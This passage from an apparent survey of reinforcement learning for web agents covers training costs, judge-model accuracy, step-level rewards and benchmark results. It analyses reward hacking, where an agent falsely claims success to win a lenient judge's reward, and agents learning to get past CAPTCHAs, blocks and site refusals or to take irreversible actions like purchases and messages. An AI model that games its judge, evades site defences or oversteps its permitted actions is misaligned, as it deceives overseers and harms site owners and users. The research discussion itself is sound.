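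The paper also covers about 15 comparison runs, with different rollout lengths, warm starts, judges and other settings. If each took 240 GPU hours, as a standard run with a 15-action limit did, they would add up to 3,600 GPU hours, or 12 times the total for the main run. Some probably stopped earlier. Still, another team adapting the method to its own tasks should expect to need several runs, because it won't know the right settings in advance.

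In one comparison, keeping the two latest screenshots in the model's input instead of one raised GPU use from about 240 to 400 hours, which added $800 at the assumed price. Success fell by 1.9 points on WebVoyager and 4.0 on DeepShop, and rose by 0.3 on Online-Mind2Web. The model's written reasoning already recorded most of what it needed from earlier pages.

Trainers can avoid some of these costs. Yang and colleagues also trained their own judge, which removes the fee for each verdict. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent that practised entirely in simulated search environments.

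### Why the models are small

Yang and colleagues chose a 4-billion-parameter model to keep the computation feasible. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 27-billion-parameter model would need nearly seven times as much. With the same number of rollouts, training would take about 2,000 GPU hours instead of 300, and the GPU bill would rise from $1,500 to about $10,000. The judge and the websites would cost about the same.

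Training also takes a lot of memory, because the hardware has to hold the weights, a proposed change for each weight and two running averages that the optimiser uses. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 64 gigabytes for the 4-billion-parameter model and 432 for the larger one, not counting the screenshots and text. Even without training, the 27-billion-parameter version of MolmoWeb 2 needs two 80-gigabyte GPUs in the setup that the forum post describes.

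A larger model may also perform only slightly better. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the same way, and it averaged 68.7% across three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the smaller model.

Longer tasks take more time and computation. They require more actions, each with its own page to load, and the agent rereads its earlier reasoning before every action. If it writes 300 tokens each time, it rereads 31,500 tokens over a 15-action rollout and 130,500 over a 30-action one, so doubling the length means about four times the rereading. Software can avoid part of this work by storing earlier calculations.

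Longer tasks are usually harder as well, so more rollouts are wasted. If the model succeeds half the time, 94% of groups of five rollouts have mixed results, and the trainer needs about 51 groups to find 48 useful ones. With a success rate of 5%, only 23% of groups are mixed, and it needs about 212. Rollouts per update rise from about 260 to 1,060, even if each rollout takes no longer.

This makes it sensible to begin with short rollouts, which also improved the result in OpenWebRL. A model trained with the 30-action limit from the start scored 7.4 points lower on WebVoyager than the one that began with a limit of 15, and slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. But a limit of 10 was too low, and the model scored 6.3 points lower on Online-Mind2Web and 6.7 points lower on DeepShop.

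Training can make rollouts shorter and cheaper. In OpenWebRL, the average number of actions fell from 14.0 to 8.9 after 80 iterations. Dividing each rollout's contribution by its number of actions, as Wei and colleagues do, works against this shortening. AsyncWebRL's failures were about 2.4 times as long as its successes, so the division weakened the penalty on each action in a failed rollout by the same factor, and the model kept writing long notes to itself. Bai, Yang and colleagues instead divided every rollout's contribution by the same constant. The time per iteration then fell by 18% to 19% over the course of training, compared with 4% to 5% when dividing by the number of actions, and the success rate was almost the same.

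### Actions that nobody can undo

Reinforcement learning depends on the model trying actions whose results it can't predict. On a live website, a bad attempt can place an order, publish a comment, delete a file or send a message to a stranger, whereas in mathematics it just wastes some computing time. Giving the rollout a low reward afterwards doesn't undo the action.

Rare mistakes add up over a training run. If one rollout in a thousand takes an unwanted action of this kind, a run of 54,000 rollouts produces 54 such actions. Correct behaviour can also be a problem, because GRPO repeats every task. If the task is to send a supplier an enquiry, five good rollouts send five enquiries, and the trainer will probably repeat the task in later iterations.

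The simplest protection is to give the agent no accounts and no money. In OpenWebRL's isolated browsers, the agent can't use a login or a payment card unless the trainer supplies one. The sofa task ends when the product is in the cart. Without accounts or money, an agent can't make most purchases, but it can still submit contact forms, sign people up for newsletters or reserve tables at restaurants that don't ask for a deposit.

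It also leaves the agent with little or no practice in handling login codes, saved addresses, order summaries or cancellations. The agent rarely reaches the point where it should stop and ask the user before continuing. Users may later want it to work in their own accounts, where it has the least experience and its mistakes do the most harm. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, warn that an agent with access to stored passwords and card details could make unauthorised purchases or use personal information to send harmful messages.

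Developers can teach some caution through examples instead of trial and error. For MolmoWeb 2, Ai2 added 4,000 examples of refusals to the training data. Le Fil IA reports that the share of harmful requests the model refused rose from 61.9% to 95.5%, and stayed at that level after reinforcement learning. But an accidental order usually starts with a reasonable request, which the agent shouldn't refuse.

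Another option is for the harness to block the click that completes a purchase. The agent can then practise every earlier step without buying anything, but it never sees the confirmation page or learns to notice mistakes in a completed order, such as the wrong quantity. The harness also has to identify the button that places the order on thousands of websites, where it might be labelled "continue" or "done". For actions like these, a copy of the website is a better place to practise, because an order there has no effect on a real shop.

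### The burden on websites and their right to refuse

A single training run puts little strain on a large website. About half of the WebGym training tasks are on 20 sites. If AsyncWebRL drew its tasks in the same proportions, 3,100 rollouts per hour would mean an average of about 78 per hour for each of those sites, which a major retailer would hardly notice. A small shop might notice eight visitors arriving from the same data centre with the same request, though the load would still be minor.

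The larger concern is the combined traffic from many developers and, later, their users. Lù and colleagues point out that serving web pages can take a lot of resources and that repeated automated visits can slow a site down for people. They expect the problem to get worse as agents make up more of the traffic. Site owners may have other objections besides server load. Agents distort visitor statistics, and an advertiser may pay for an accidental click like the one on the Forbes home page. A shop may want customers to see its recommendations, which an agent has no reason to look at.

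Owners respond with bot defences that also hinder people. As agents get better at solving CAPTCHAs, owners make the puzzles harder, and Lù and colleagues note that this creates barriers for legitimate human visitors. A website can also publish a robots.txt file listing the areas that automated visitors should avoid, and regulators could require large companies to obey it. But the file doesn't distinguish a program that copies the whole site from an agent that helps a disabled person use it, so strict enforcement would block both.

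Trainers must decide how to treat these refusals. Avoiding blocked websites, as WebGym does, at least stops the repeated visits. The commercial browser service behind OpenWebRL's official test scores solves CAPTCHAs instead. This makes the scores more stable and easier to compare with earlier work that used the same service, but from the site owner's point of view it overrides a refusal.

The reward can also train agents to evade blocks. An agent that gets past a block and completes the task receives a reward of 1, while one that stops at the block receives 0. GRPO then reinforces whatever the agent did to get past the block. That may be harmless, such as finding the same information on another site, but it could also be a way of appearing human. A trainer who wants agents to respect blocks has to reward that, for example by giving credit when the agent stops and reports that the site doesn't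 allow automated access.

Many websites restrict automated access in their terms of service, but companies disagree about how these restrictions apply to an agent acting for a customer. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser. Amazon objected that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent following a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer.

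That argument is much weaker for training. No customer has asked for the sofa, and the shop has no prospect of a sale. The trainer uses the shop's servers to improve its own product, and the shop gets nothing in return unless the two have an agreement. Looking only at public product pages is less intrusive than acting inside a customer's account, but the trainer can't rely on a customer's consent.

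### A separate interface for agents

Lù and colleagues argue that existing interfaces are wrong for web agents, because web pages suit people and programming interfaces suit software developers. They propose that websites offer an *agentic web interface*, designed for agents, alongside their normal pages.

Part of their case for an agentic interface is efficiency, because it could send only the information that the agent needs. The full underlying structure of a web page can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, an agent that reads such a page at each of 20 steps costs about $40 for one task. Screenshots are much cheaper to process, but they omit things like the contents of a closed menu.

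An interface built for agents could also give site owners more control. An owner could let agents do more than the site's existing programming interface permits but less than a human visitor can, and could queue agents so that they don't slow the site down for people. Lù and colleagues set out six principles for such interfaces. The interfaces should follow a common standard, keep people in control, include safeguards against harmful agents and content, represent pages efficiently, be cheap to host and be easy for developers to add. To keep people in control, an interface should let a person pause an agent mid-task and change its instructions.

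The proposal would help most with load and access, because an owner who offers such an interface is telling agents what they may do. Owners would also save some of the effort they now put into handling the extra traffic. Lù and colleagues suggest that coding agents could help build the interfaces. But a shop that earns money from advertising or impulse purchases may prefer that agents stay away, even if hosting becomes cheaper. Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype because they think researchers, developers and site owners should work out the design together.

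An agentic interface would remove many of the misplaced clicks and unexpected pop-ups in training, but any orders the agent placed would still be real. Trainers would also need test accounts where purchases have no effect and where they can reset the cart, stock and messages after each rollout. Only the site's owner can provide these accounts on the real site. And as long as many websites lack agentic interfaces, an agent that has practised only on such interfaces will be unprepared for the ordinary pages its users need.

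## How can a trainer tell whether the agent succeeded, and which step mattered?

A site owner who provided test accounts could also tell the trainer whether an order had gone through. Without that help, the trainer has only the record of what happened in the agent's browser.

On a live site, the trainer relies on a judge model to decide whether the agent succeeded. A program could at most read the final page, and someone would have to write a check for each task and repair it after every redesign. Yang and colleagues train on about 2,200 tasks from many different sites. Many tasks also have no fixed answer. For example, the cheapest black leather sofa depends on what the shop has in stock that day.

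### What the judge reads

The judge in OpenWebRL receives the instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions with the browser's message about the effect of each. Its prompt gives the screenshots priority if they conflict with the list of actions. The judge may accept a claim that no screenshot shows, but only if the claim fits the rest of the evidence. If the instruction contains two tasks and the agent completes only one, the rollout fails.

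The judge writes its reasoning and ends with "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS", which a small program converts to 1 or 0. The program looks for "NOT SUCCESS" first because "SUCCESS" appears in both verdicts.

This procedure worked well on the failed dentist search. The agent's answer looked complete, with a name, an address, a 5.0 rating and a distance of 0.2 miles, but the judge detected from the screenshots that the site was still searching around the wrong town.

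Three screenshots cover most of a four-step search but only a small part of a long shopping task. If the agent saw a sofa's star rating on the sixth page and filled the cart on the fourteenth, the judge may have only the agent's own report of the rating.

*RMSWeb* shows that a judge can wrongly fail a rollout when it lacks evidence. The paper's agent reads the page's underlying text as well as the screenshot, while the judge supplied with WebTailBench, a set of 609 live-website tasks, relies mainly on a selection of screenshots. A review of every rollout this judge failed found that in about 42% of the wrongly failed ones, the screenshots weren't enough and the proof was in the page text. In about 37%, the full set of screenshots contained the proof, but the judge had overlooked some of them. The remaining 21% were reasoning errors, such as inventing a requirement or failing a booking search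 that correctly reported no availability.

They then used a different judge for their WebTailBench scores. That may well be fairer to their agent, but they checked only the runs marked as failures, so they could find successes wrongly marked as failures but not the reverse.

### How mistakes weaken the signal

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and a short formula shows what they do to the reward. Let p be the agent's true success rate on a task. The judge passes some share of the real successes, called the true positive rate or TPR, and some share of the real failures, called the false positive rate or FPR. The average reward is

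observed reward = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The average reward is then 0.34 when the true success rate is 30%, and 0.50 when it is 50%. The success rate rises by 20 points but the reward rises by only 16, because the judge scales any change in the success rate by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 here.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the FPR at the front of the formula, which raises every rollout's expected reward equally, cancels out. This leaves the learning signal multiplied by TPR − FPR, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, explains. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same factor and finds that if it is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. If it is negative, the judge is more likely to pass a failure than a success, and training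 makes the model worse. Sakib's result, that missing a share q of the successes multiplies the average update by 1 − q, is the case with an FPR of zero.

The same FPR makes rewards less reliable on hard tasks. With a 5% success rate, 1,000 rollouts contain 50 successes and 950 failures. The judge above passes 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded rollouts are failures. A stricter judge that passed only 70% of successes but 1% of failures would pass 35 successes and about 10 failures. The stricter judge is better for tasks the model rarely completes, even though it misses more successes.

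Purely random mistakes seem to do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the verdicts while training on programming tasks. The best test score during the run was 0.892 with 5% of each kind of error and 0.869 with 30% of each. With 50% of each, the verdicts are random, and the best score was still 0.781, which is presumably close to what the model can do without learning anything about correctness. If so, the run with 30% errors kept about four fifths of the possible gain, although TPR − FPR was only 0.4. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs with the same random seed, so the exact fraction is unreliable.

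### When the agent can cause the mistakes

The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the rollout succeeded. In practice, they also depend on what the agent does and writes. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

Suppose the agent can approach the sofa task in two ways. It can search properly, which succeeds 30% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.34 from the judge above. Or it can open any black sofa and confidently state in its final answer that the sofa meets every requirement. This never succeeds, but if the judge accepts the claim half the time, it earns an average reward of 0.50. Training therefore shifts the model towards the second approach, and the average reward rises while the true success rate falls from 30% to zero.

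This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The agent can learn it without planning to, because GRPO reinforces the misleading answer once the agent has produced it by chance a few times. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't prevent this, because the FPR now differs between the rollouts in a group.

Yang and colleagues saw something like this when they compared three judges. Their default was GPT-4.1. The second was an 8-billion-parameter model they trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts on 12,500 rollouts. The third was Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model of the same size, without this training.

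The trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 other rollouts from different stages of training. The agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% on the three benchmarks, nearly the same as the 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first agent scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. DeepShop has only 150 tasks, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The WebVoyager gap is about two standard errors, so it may be real.

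The agent earned higher rewards during training with the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as judge than with the other two judges, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. A trainer who looked only at the reward would have picked this run.

An agreement rate of 89.8%, or 51 disagreements in 500 rollouts, also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the small judge makes. Combined with the paper's other accuracy measure, an F1 score of 92.1%, it implies that both judges passed about 297 of the rollouts. The small judge would therefore pass 25% of the rollouts that GPT-4.1 fails if all 51 disagreements were false passes, and none of them if all were false failures. These two cases would have very different effects on training. The good result suggests that the agent didn't find much to exploit, at least over a run of this length.

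Success can fall while rewards rise even when the judge is sound. In another comparison, the researchers updated the model three times on each batch of rollouts instead of twice. Rewards stayed high, but the success rate peaked early and then declined, which they attribute to reusing the same rollouts too much. In both cases, the problem showed up in a separate test but not in the reward.

A separate test also needs a judge. GPT-4.1 scored the comparison that revealed the problem with the untuned model, while GPT-4o and o4-mini scored the final benchmarks. Since neither of these two was used in training, the agents must have learned more than how to get high scores from GPT-4.1. But all three judges come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

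### Do judges agree with people?

Agreement with GPT-4.1 is only useful if GPT-4.1 is usually right. AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 trajectories that human experts labelled, gives some idea of how accurate such models are as judges. On it, Yang and colleagues' small judge had a precision of 72.8% and a recall of 72.5%, so about 27% of the rollouts it passed were failures according to the experts, and it missed about 27% of the successes. GPT-4o passed more of the successes (80.3%), but 32% of the rollouts it passed were failures.

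The researchers regard their result as a lower bound because the trajectories come from other agents with different actions and mostly lack the browser messages that the judge normally reads. This is a fair point about their own judge, but it explains less about GPT-4o's many mistakes, since GPT-4o had no special training on those messages.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares three judges' verdicts with human labels on two sets of trajectories. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

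| Judge | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier (the paper's own) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| WebJudge (from Xue and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| WebVoyager judge (from He and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.13 |

When exactly half of the trajectories succeed, kappa equals TPR − FPR, the factor that multiplies the learning signal. Real proportions will differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a judge with a kappa of 0.13 would leave very little learning signal.

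The earlier judges used older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Switching them to GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly, so a judge's design seems to matter more than its model. The Universal Verifier also rarely marks a failed attempt as a success, as training on hard tasks requires. Its false positive rate on the second set is 8%.

These agreement rates matter for benchmark scores as well as training. OpenWebRL's WebVoyager results use the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, the combination with the lowest agreement in the table. A difference of a few points between two agents on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even with 595 tasks.

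A code check gives a cleaner comparison than human labels, but it requires tasks with known answers. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to fill in forms on invented web pages, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the judge. They later ran the agent in a real browser, where a program could compare the submitted values with the correct ones. The judge never failed a rollout that the program passed, but it passed 7.5% to 10.4% of those that the program failed. Its TPR − FPR is therefore about 0.9, close to the maximum of 1.

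The judge's mistakes were not random, though. In one training task the correct total was 21,042, but the judge passed two rollouts that had submitted 10,102 and 8,862, so training may have reinforced bad arithmetic. In another, the correct total was 446.04, and the judge passed all six rollouts even though their wrong answers were visible. That task would have taught the model nothing, because all six rewards were the same. Hashmi and colleagues selected these examples, so they show that the judge makes such errors but not how often.

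The judge may have had similar trouble with tasks like the sofa task, which ask for the cheapest item that meets every requirement. In the browser, none of the agent's 60 attempts at such tasks passed the program's check, at any stage of training. On simulated versions of the same pages, the judge had passed 40% to 58% of attempts. Part of this gap probably comes from the simulation, which accepted some faulty commands and could display values the agent had never entered.

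One easy precaution is to tell the judge, as Hashmi and colleagues do, that the agent's closing claim of success is not enough. But the judge can't ignore the final message altogether, because on many tasks the message is the result the user asked for.

### Groups where every attempt fails

Even with a perfect judge, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group fail is 0.95^8, or about 66%. At a success rate of 1%, it is 92%.

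In the first round of agent training that Hashmi and colleagues recorded, 178 of 300 groups consisted of attempts that all received the same reward. That count includes groups where every attempt succeeded.

The usual remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which OpenWebRL uses to replace such groups with mixed ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a version without this filter, which collected a fixed number of groups, useful or not. The number of useful groups then varied between updates, and the rewards and success rate became less stable and improved more slowly.

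Dynamic sampling makes the updates steadier, but the model still learns nothing directly from a task it always fails. It can improve at such a task only if something it learns on easier tasks carries over.

When the judge is lenient, the filter also keeps many groups that contain no real success. Take groups of eight rollouts with a 5% success rate and the judge that passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. All eight rollouts fail in 66% of groups, and the judge passes at least one of them in 57% of those cases. So about 38% of all groups have mixed rewards but no real success, while only about 32% have mixed rewards and at least one real success. The filter keeps both kinds, so more than half of the groups it keeps contain no real success. If the judge passes just one rollout in such a group, GRPO gives that failure an advantage of +2.65, the same large advantage it gives to a rare success.

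### One score for thirty steps

Even when a group contains a real success, the trainer still doesn't know which steps produced it. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the attempt. The success rate is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A failed rollout contains about two wrong steps on average, and GRPO penalises the 28 or so correct steps just as much.

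On average, the method still favors correct steps over wrong ones. In this example, every step of a success gets an advantage of about +1.9 and every step of a failure about −0.5. Correct steps occur in both kinds of rollout and average +0.03, while wrong steps occur only in failures and so average −0.5. But +0.03 is tiny compared with how much the advantage varies between rollouts. Averaging out that variation takes many rollouts, and each one takes minutes on a live website.

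Two projects from 2026 try to find out which steps mattered. One compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, and the other scores the agent as it works. So far, neither has trained on live websites.

### Comparing a success with a failure

*RMSWeb* pairs recorded attempts at the same task, either a success with a failure or a short success with a long one. A program then looks for the last point where the agent was on comparable pages in both attempts but acted differently. It compares the pages' addresses and visible elements, the agent's notes and the progress so far, and ignores trivial differences such as scrolling.

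In one pair, both attempts to edit a submitted application on SEEK, a job site, had reached a sign-in panel. In one attempt the agent clicked the sign-in button, and in the other it scrolled away. In another pair, a security page blocked both attempts to research selling a car through Carvana. In one the agent opened a different search engine, and in the other it only wrote a plan, which changed nothing in the browser.

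The researchers keep the page and the action from the successful side, and discard the rest. This produced about 4,500 examples. In training, the model sees one of these pages and proposes eight actions, and a program scores each against the recorded one:

- 1.0 for an exact match
- 0.7 if the main part is right, such as the correct element or web page with a minor setting wrong
- 0.3 for the right type of action with the wrong target
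- 0 for anything else

The agent now receives its reward after a single step, and this stage uses no judge. The scale avoids the mistake of treating "click element 18" and "click element 19" as similar actions because their text is almost identical, when they may do entirely different things.

Partial scores can make GRPO reinforce a wrong action. If the best of the eight actions is a click on the wrong element that scores 0.3, and the others score 0, GRPO would reinforce that click. The trainer therefore applies GRPO to a group only if the scores differ enough and at least one action scores 0.55 or more. Dynamic sampling would discard the remaining groups, but this trainer keeps many of them and trains the model directly on the recorded action, as in supervised fine-tuning. This correction is strong when the model gave the recorded action a low probability, and small when the probability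 was already high, in which case it mostly prevents forgetting.

On top of supervised fine-tuning, the full method improved success rates on live websites at both model sizes:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 82.7% → 86.4% | 59.4% → 66.4% | 55.4% → 57.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 86.5% → 87.6% | 66.1% → 68.1% | 51.6% → 59.3% |

Training the smaller model on all recorded steps, instead of only the decisive ones, lowered its scores on the three benchmarks by 2.0, 5.7 and 4.8 points. The direct corrections mattered most on Online-Mind2Web, where the model scored 60.6% without them, barely above the 59.4% it had before reinforcement learning. Surprisingly, removing the 0.55 threshold as well raised the score to 62.7%. The difference is small enough to be chance, or the threshold may discard useful groups when there are no corrections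 to make up for the loss.

The researchers acknowledge that the method is limited. The reward measures whether the model's action matched the recording, so a different action that would also have worked gets a low score. The last difference between two attempts also may not have caused the failure. On a live website, two attempts can involve the same actions and end differently, and the program would then have to attribute the failure to some earlier difference that didn't matter. The researchers consider practice in a real browser, with rewards for actual outcomes, the most promising next step.

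### Asking yes/no questions along the way

Zhang, Dai and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) take the other approach in *CLIFT*. They build a list of yes/no questions about the agent's behaviour. One might be whether the agent has applied the price filter that the task requires. Each question applies to certain web addresses and has a label marking "yes" as a sign of progress or of failure.

A model that writes such questions will produce some bad ones, so the trainer checks each question against a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The trainer compares the judge's average score for rollouts where the answer was "yes" with the average where it was "no". It uses a question only if there are enough observations, a large enough difference between the averages and few enough disagreements with the judge. For example, if the average score is 0.5 higher for "yes" and the measured disagreement is a quarter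 of the permitted maximum, the question's weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Because a question can be reliable on one site and useless on another, the trainer keeps separate records for individual pages, whole sites and all sites together, and uses the most specific record that meets these thresholds.

During training, the judge scores every step, and the questions can add to that score:

step reward = judge's score + β × max(0, weighted answers)

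Here β sets how much the questions count. Signs of failure can cancel signs of progress, but they can't push the reward below the judge's score. Zhang and colleagues chose this limit because earlier versions that mixed the two freely made the rewards collapse. The drawback is that mistakes in the answers can only make the reward too high, which invites reward hacking. The original model, without the changes made in training, answers the questions, which gives some protection because the agent can't become more lenient in grading its own work as it learns.

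For each step, the trainer then adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the rollout, giving later rewards less weight. It compares this total only with the totals from rollouts that were at the same address at the same step. A click on the results page is compared with other clicks on that page, so a good step can score higher than the others even if its rollout failed.

The main test used WebArena Infinity, a set of self-hosted business applications where programs check the outcome, so a lenient judge can't inflate the scores. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, completed 61.8% of the tasks before training. Ordinary GRPO with the same judge raised this to 64.7%, while CLIFT raised it to 72.6%. Successful attempts took an average of 18.5 steps after ordinary GRPO, compared with 16.0 after CLIFT, which suggests that the agent had learned which steps were worth taking.

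That is a large gain for a change in scoring alone, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the questions. CLIFT also differs from ordinary GRPO in that it scores individual steps and compares them by address, and either difference might account for much of the improvement.

Nobody has trained an agent this way on live websites, and comparing steps by address would probably work less well there. Eight attempts at the sofa task could be on eight different product pages by the tenth step. The published formula gives a step an advantage of zero when there is no other step at the same address to compare it with, so the model would learn nothing from that step.

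The questions proved useful on live websites for a different purpose, choosing between finished attempts. Zhang and colleagues adapted their list for Online-Mind2Web by adding questions about blocked pages, invented information and half-applied filters. Of the 132 questions, 100 passed the test against judged rollouts. The agent attempts each task several times, and the model compares two attempts at a time, using the answers as evidence. It switches away from the first attempt only if a majority of repeated votes favours the other. With up to four attempts and no training, GPT-5.5 improved from 49.7% to 61.0%.

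A language model also scored these results, so some of the gain may come from picking attempts that look successful to a judge. The method also needs several complete attempts at every task. Repeating a price lookup is harmless, but repeating a purchase could place several orders.

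## What has reinforcement learning on live websites achieved so far?

Researchers have published work on training web agents on live websites for about two years. In the two most recent projects, adding reinforcement learning produced success rates on Online-Mind2Web 10 to 20 points higher than training on demonstrations alone. The agents' absolute success rates are much less certain. One team scored its own agent at 67% on that benchmark, and another team later scored the same agent at 28%.

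### Learning only from successes

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator(PAE)* (2024) describes a loop in which a proposer generates tasks, such as finding directions between two places or buying a particular item. The agent attempts them, and an evaluator judges the attempts and supplies the reward. Nobody has to write the practice tasks or label the results. The researchers then test the agent on human-written tasks it has never seen.

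WebGym, which Bai and colleagues released in January 2026, works on a much larger scale, with nearly 300,000 tasks, three times as many as an earlier collection called TTI. Each task comes with a rubric for the judge. One task asks for the product code of a laminate benchtop on an Australian supplier's site, and the untrained model gets stuck repeating the same action. Training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 26.2% to 42.9%. The model never visited any of the test websites in training, so it can't have improved by memorising where the buttons are.

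Yang and colleagues classify both projects as *online filtered behaviour cloning*, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning with the model's own successes as the demonstrations.

Filtered cloning trains only on successful rollouts, while GRPO also uses the failures. If one rollout in eight succeeds, GRPO makes the actions in the other seven slightly less likely. If seven succeed, GRPO puts its largest weight, −2.65, on the one failure, while filtered cloning trains only on what the model can already do.

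Filtered cloning makes successful actions more likely, which also makes the alternatives less likely because probabilities must add up to 1. With fresh rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, its average update for any one task points in the same direction as GRPO's. The two methods differ in how noisy their updates are and in how much each task counts. Filtered cloning takes most of its examples from tasks the model usually completes, whereas GRPO gives no weight to tasks the model always completes and extra weight to rare successes. Training on failures as well seems to help, since the version of AsyncWebRL that did so scored about 6 points higher than the version trained only on successes.

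*OpAgent* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, also trained a vision-language model by online reinforcement learning on real websites. Ant Group's researchers argue that recorded trajectories can't capture the random changes and immediate feedback of the open web. Their headline score of 71.6% is weak evidence for that, because it comes from WebArena, which uses self-hosted copies of websites. The full system that achieved it also has separate components for planning, locating elements on the page, reflecting on errors and summarising, so training on live websites may account for only a small part of the score.

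### OpenWebRL

OpenWebRL, from June 2026, is the most informative of these projects, because Yang and colleagues report scores for each stage of training and retrained the model many times, changing one setting each time. They began with 292,000 tasks from WebGym and cut them to about 2,200, removing near-duplicates and anything that overlapped with the benchmarks. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 412 demonstrations, then used GRPO to train it on the 2,200 tasks.

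| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| 235B model that produced the demonstrations | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The demonstrations added 12.7 points to the average, and reinforcement learning added another 16.4. More surprisingly, the small model then beat its teacher (last row) on all three benchmarks, though the teacher is nearly 60 times as large and a student that only imitates would normally stay below its teacher. The lead on Online-Mind2Web is small enough to be chance, but the other two are over 7 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model things that it could not have copied from the teacher. The teacher had no such training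 and would probably have improved with it too.

OpenWebRL also used far fewer demonstrations than its competitors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Ai2's first MolmoWeb agent learned by imitation from about 278,500 trajectories and averaged 51.9% on the same benchmarks. This comparison somewhat overstates OpenWebRL's advantage, because Qwen3-VL-8B, from the model family that OpenWebRL started with, already averages 48.0% without any web training. OpenWebRL's main run also took about 54,000 rollouts, or attempts, on its 2,200 tasks, roughly 25 for each task.

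The 4B model's average is also close to those of some commercial systems. Yang and colleagues list GPT-5 at 65.8% and Google's computer-use model at 69.3%. Both had up to 100 steps per task, while OpenWebRL had 30. However, both commercial models date from 2025 and other teams had measured them earlier, so the small open model caught up with the previous year's commercial agents.

### Short rollouts first, then longer ones

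Raising the step limit from 15 to 30 for the last 50 iterations improved the results a little. A model trained only with the 15-step limit scored 70.1% on WebVoyager, 65.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 63.3% on DeepShop, which was 4.0, 2.0 and 0.7 points lower than the model trained with the increase.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the shorter limit stabilises early exploration and that the longer one then teaches the model to handle long tasks. The lower scores of the model that started with 30 steps support the first claim. The results support the second claim less well, because the longer rollouts helped most on WebVoyager, which has the easiest tasks, and hardly at all on DeepShop, where an agent must satisfy several requirements at once. The gains of 2.0 and 0.7 points could also easily be due to chance, and some of the improvement may come from training for longer.

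### What the model learned to do differently

During training, the average rollout fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 and from about 10,900 tokens to 7,900. Part of this drop is probably due to the higher success rate, since failed attempts tend to run longer.

But each response got longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues searched the responses for wording typical of certain kinds of reasoning. Steps in which the model summarised what it had done grew from an average of 332 tokens to 542. Steps in which it diagnosed an obstacle, such as a blocked page, grew from 273 to 440. Plans to retry and checks that a requirement had been met also became longer and more frequent. Steps with none of these patterns grew only from 282 to 325 tokens.

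So the model learned to write more at the points where there was something to work out. Nothing in the reward asked for this.

The share of steps that mentioned an obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, mostly because rollouts shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The number of such steps per rollout barely changed, from about 2.0 to 2.1, and summaries went from about 2.0 per rollout to 1.9. The model wrote at greater length about obstacles and cut out many of the routine steps in between. Searching for typical wording can't show whether the longer diagnoses were any better.

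### The agent's reasoning as its memory

When Yang and colleagues removed the agent's earlier reasoning, its performance fell by 23.7 points on Online-Mind2Web, 14.6 on WebVoyager and 8.6 on DeepShop. All three figures come from training with the 15-step limit.

On Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning did not make up for the loss of the model's earlier reasoning. The model without that reasoning scored 41.3% after reinforcement learning, while the warm-started model with its reasoning intact had scored 47.0% before it. The loss may have lowered scores less on DeepShop because a shop's results page often shows which filters are already on, so the agent can read some of its progress from the screen.

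### Four attempts instead of one

Yang and colleagues also gave the agent four attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, the 4B model solved over 90% of the tasks across the three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a range of ways to complete tasks as well as better individual actions.

The same result shows that a single attempt is unreliable. The agent fails about a third of the tasks on any one try, even though it can do most of the tasks it fails. To benefit from repeated attempts, a user needs some way to recognise the successful one, such as the yes/no questions in CLIFT.

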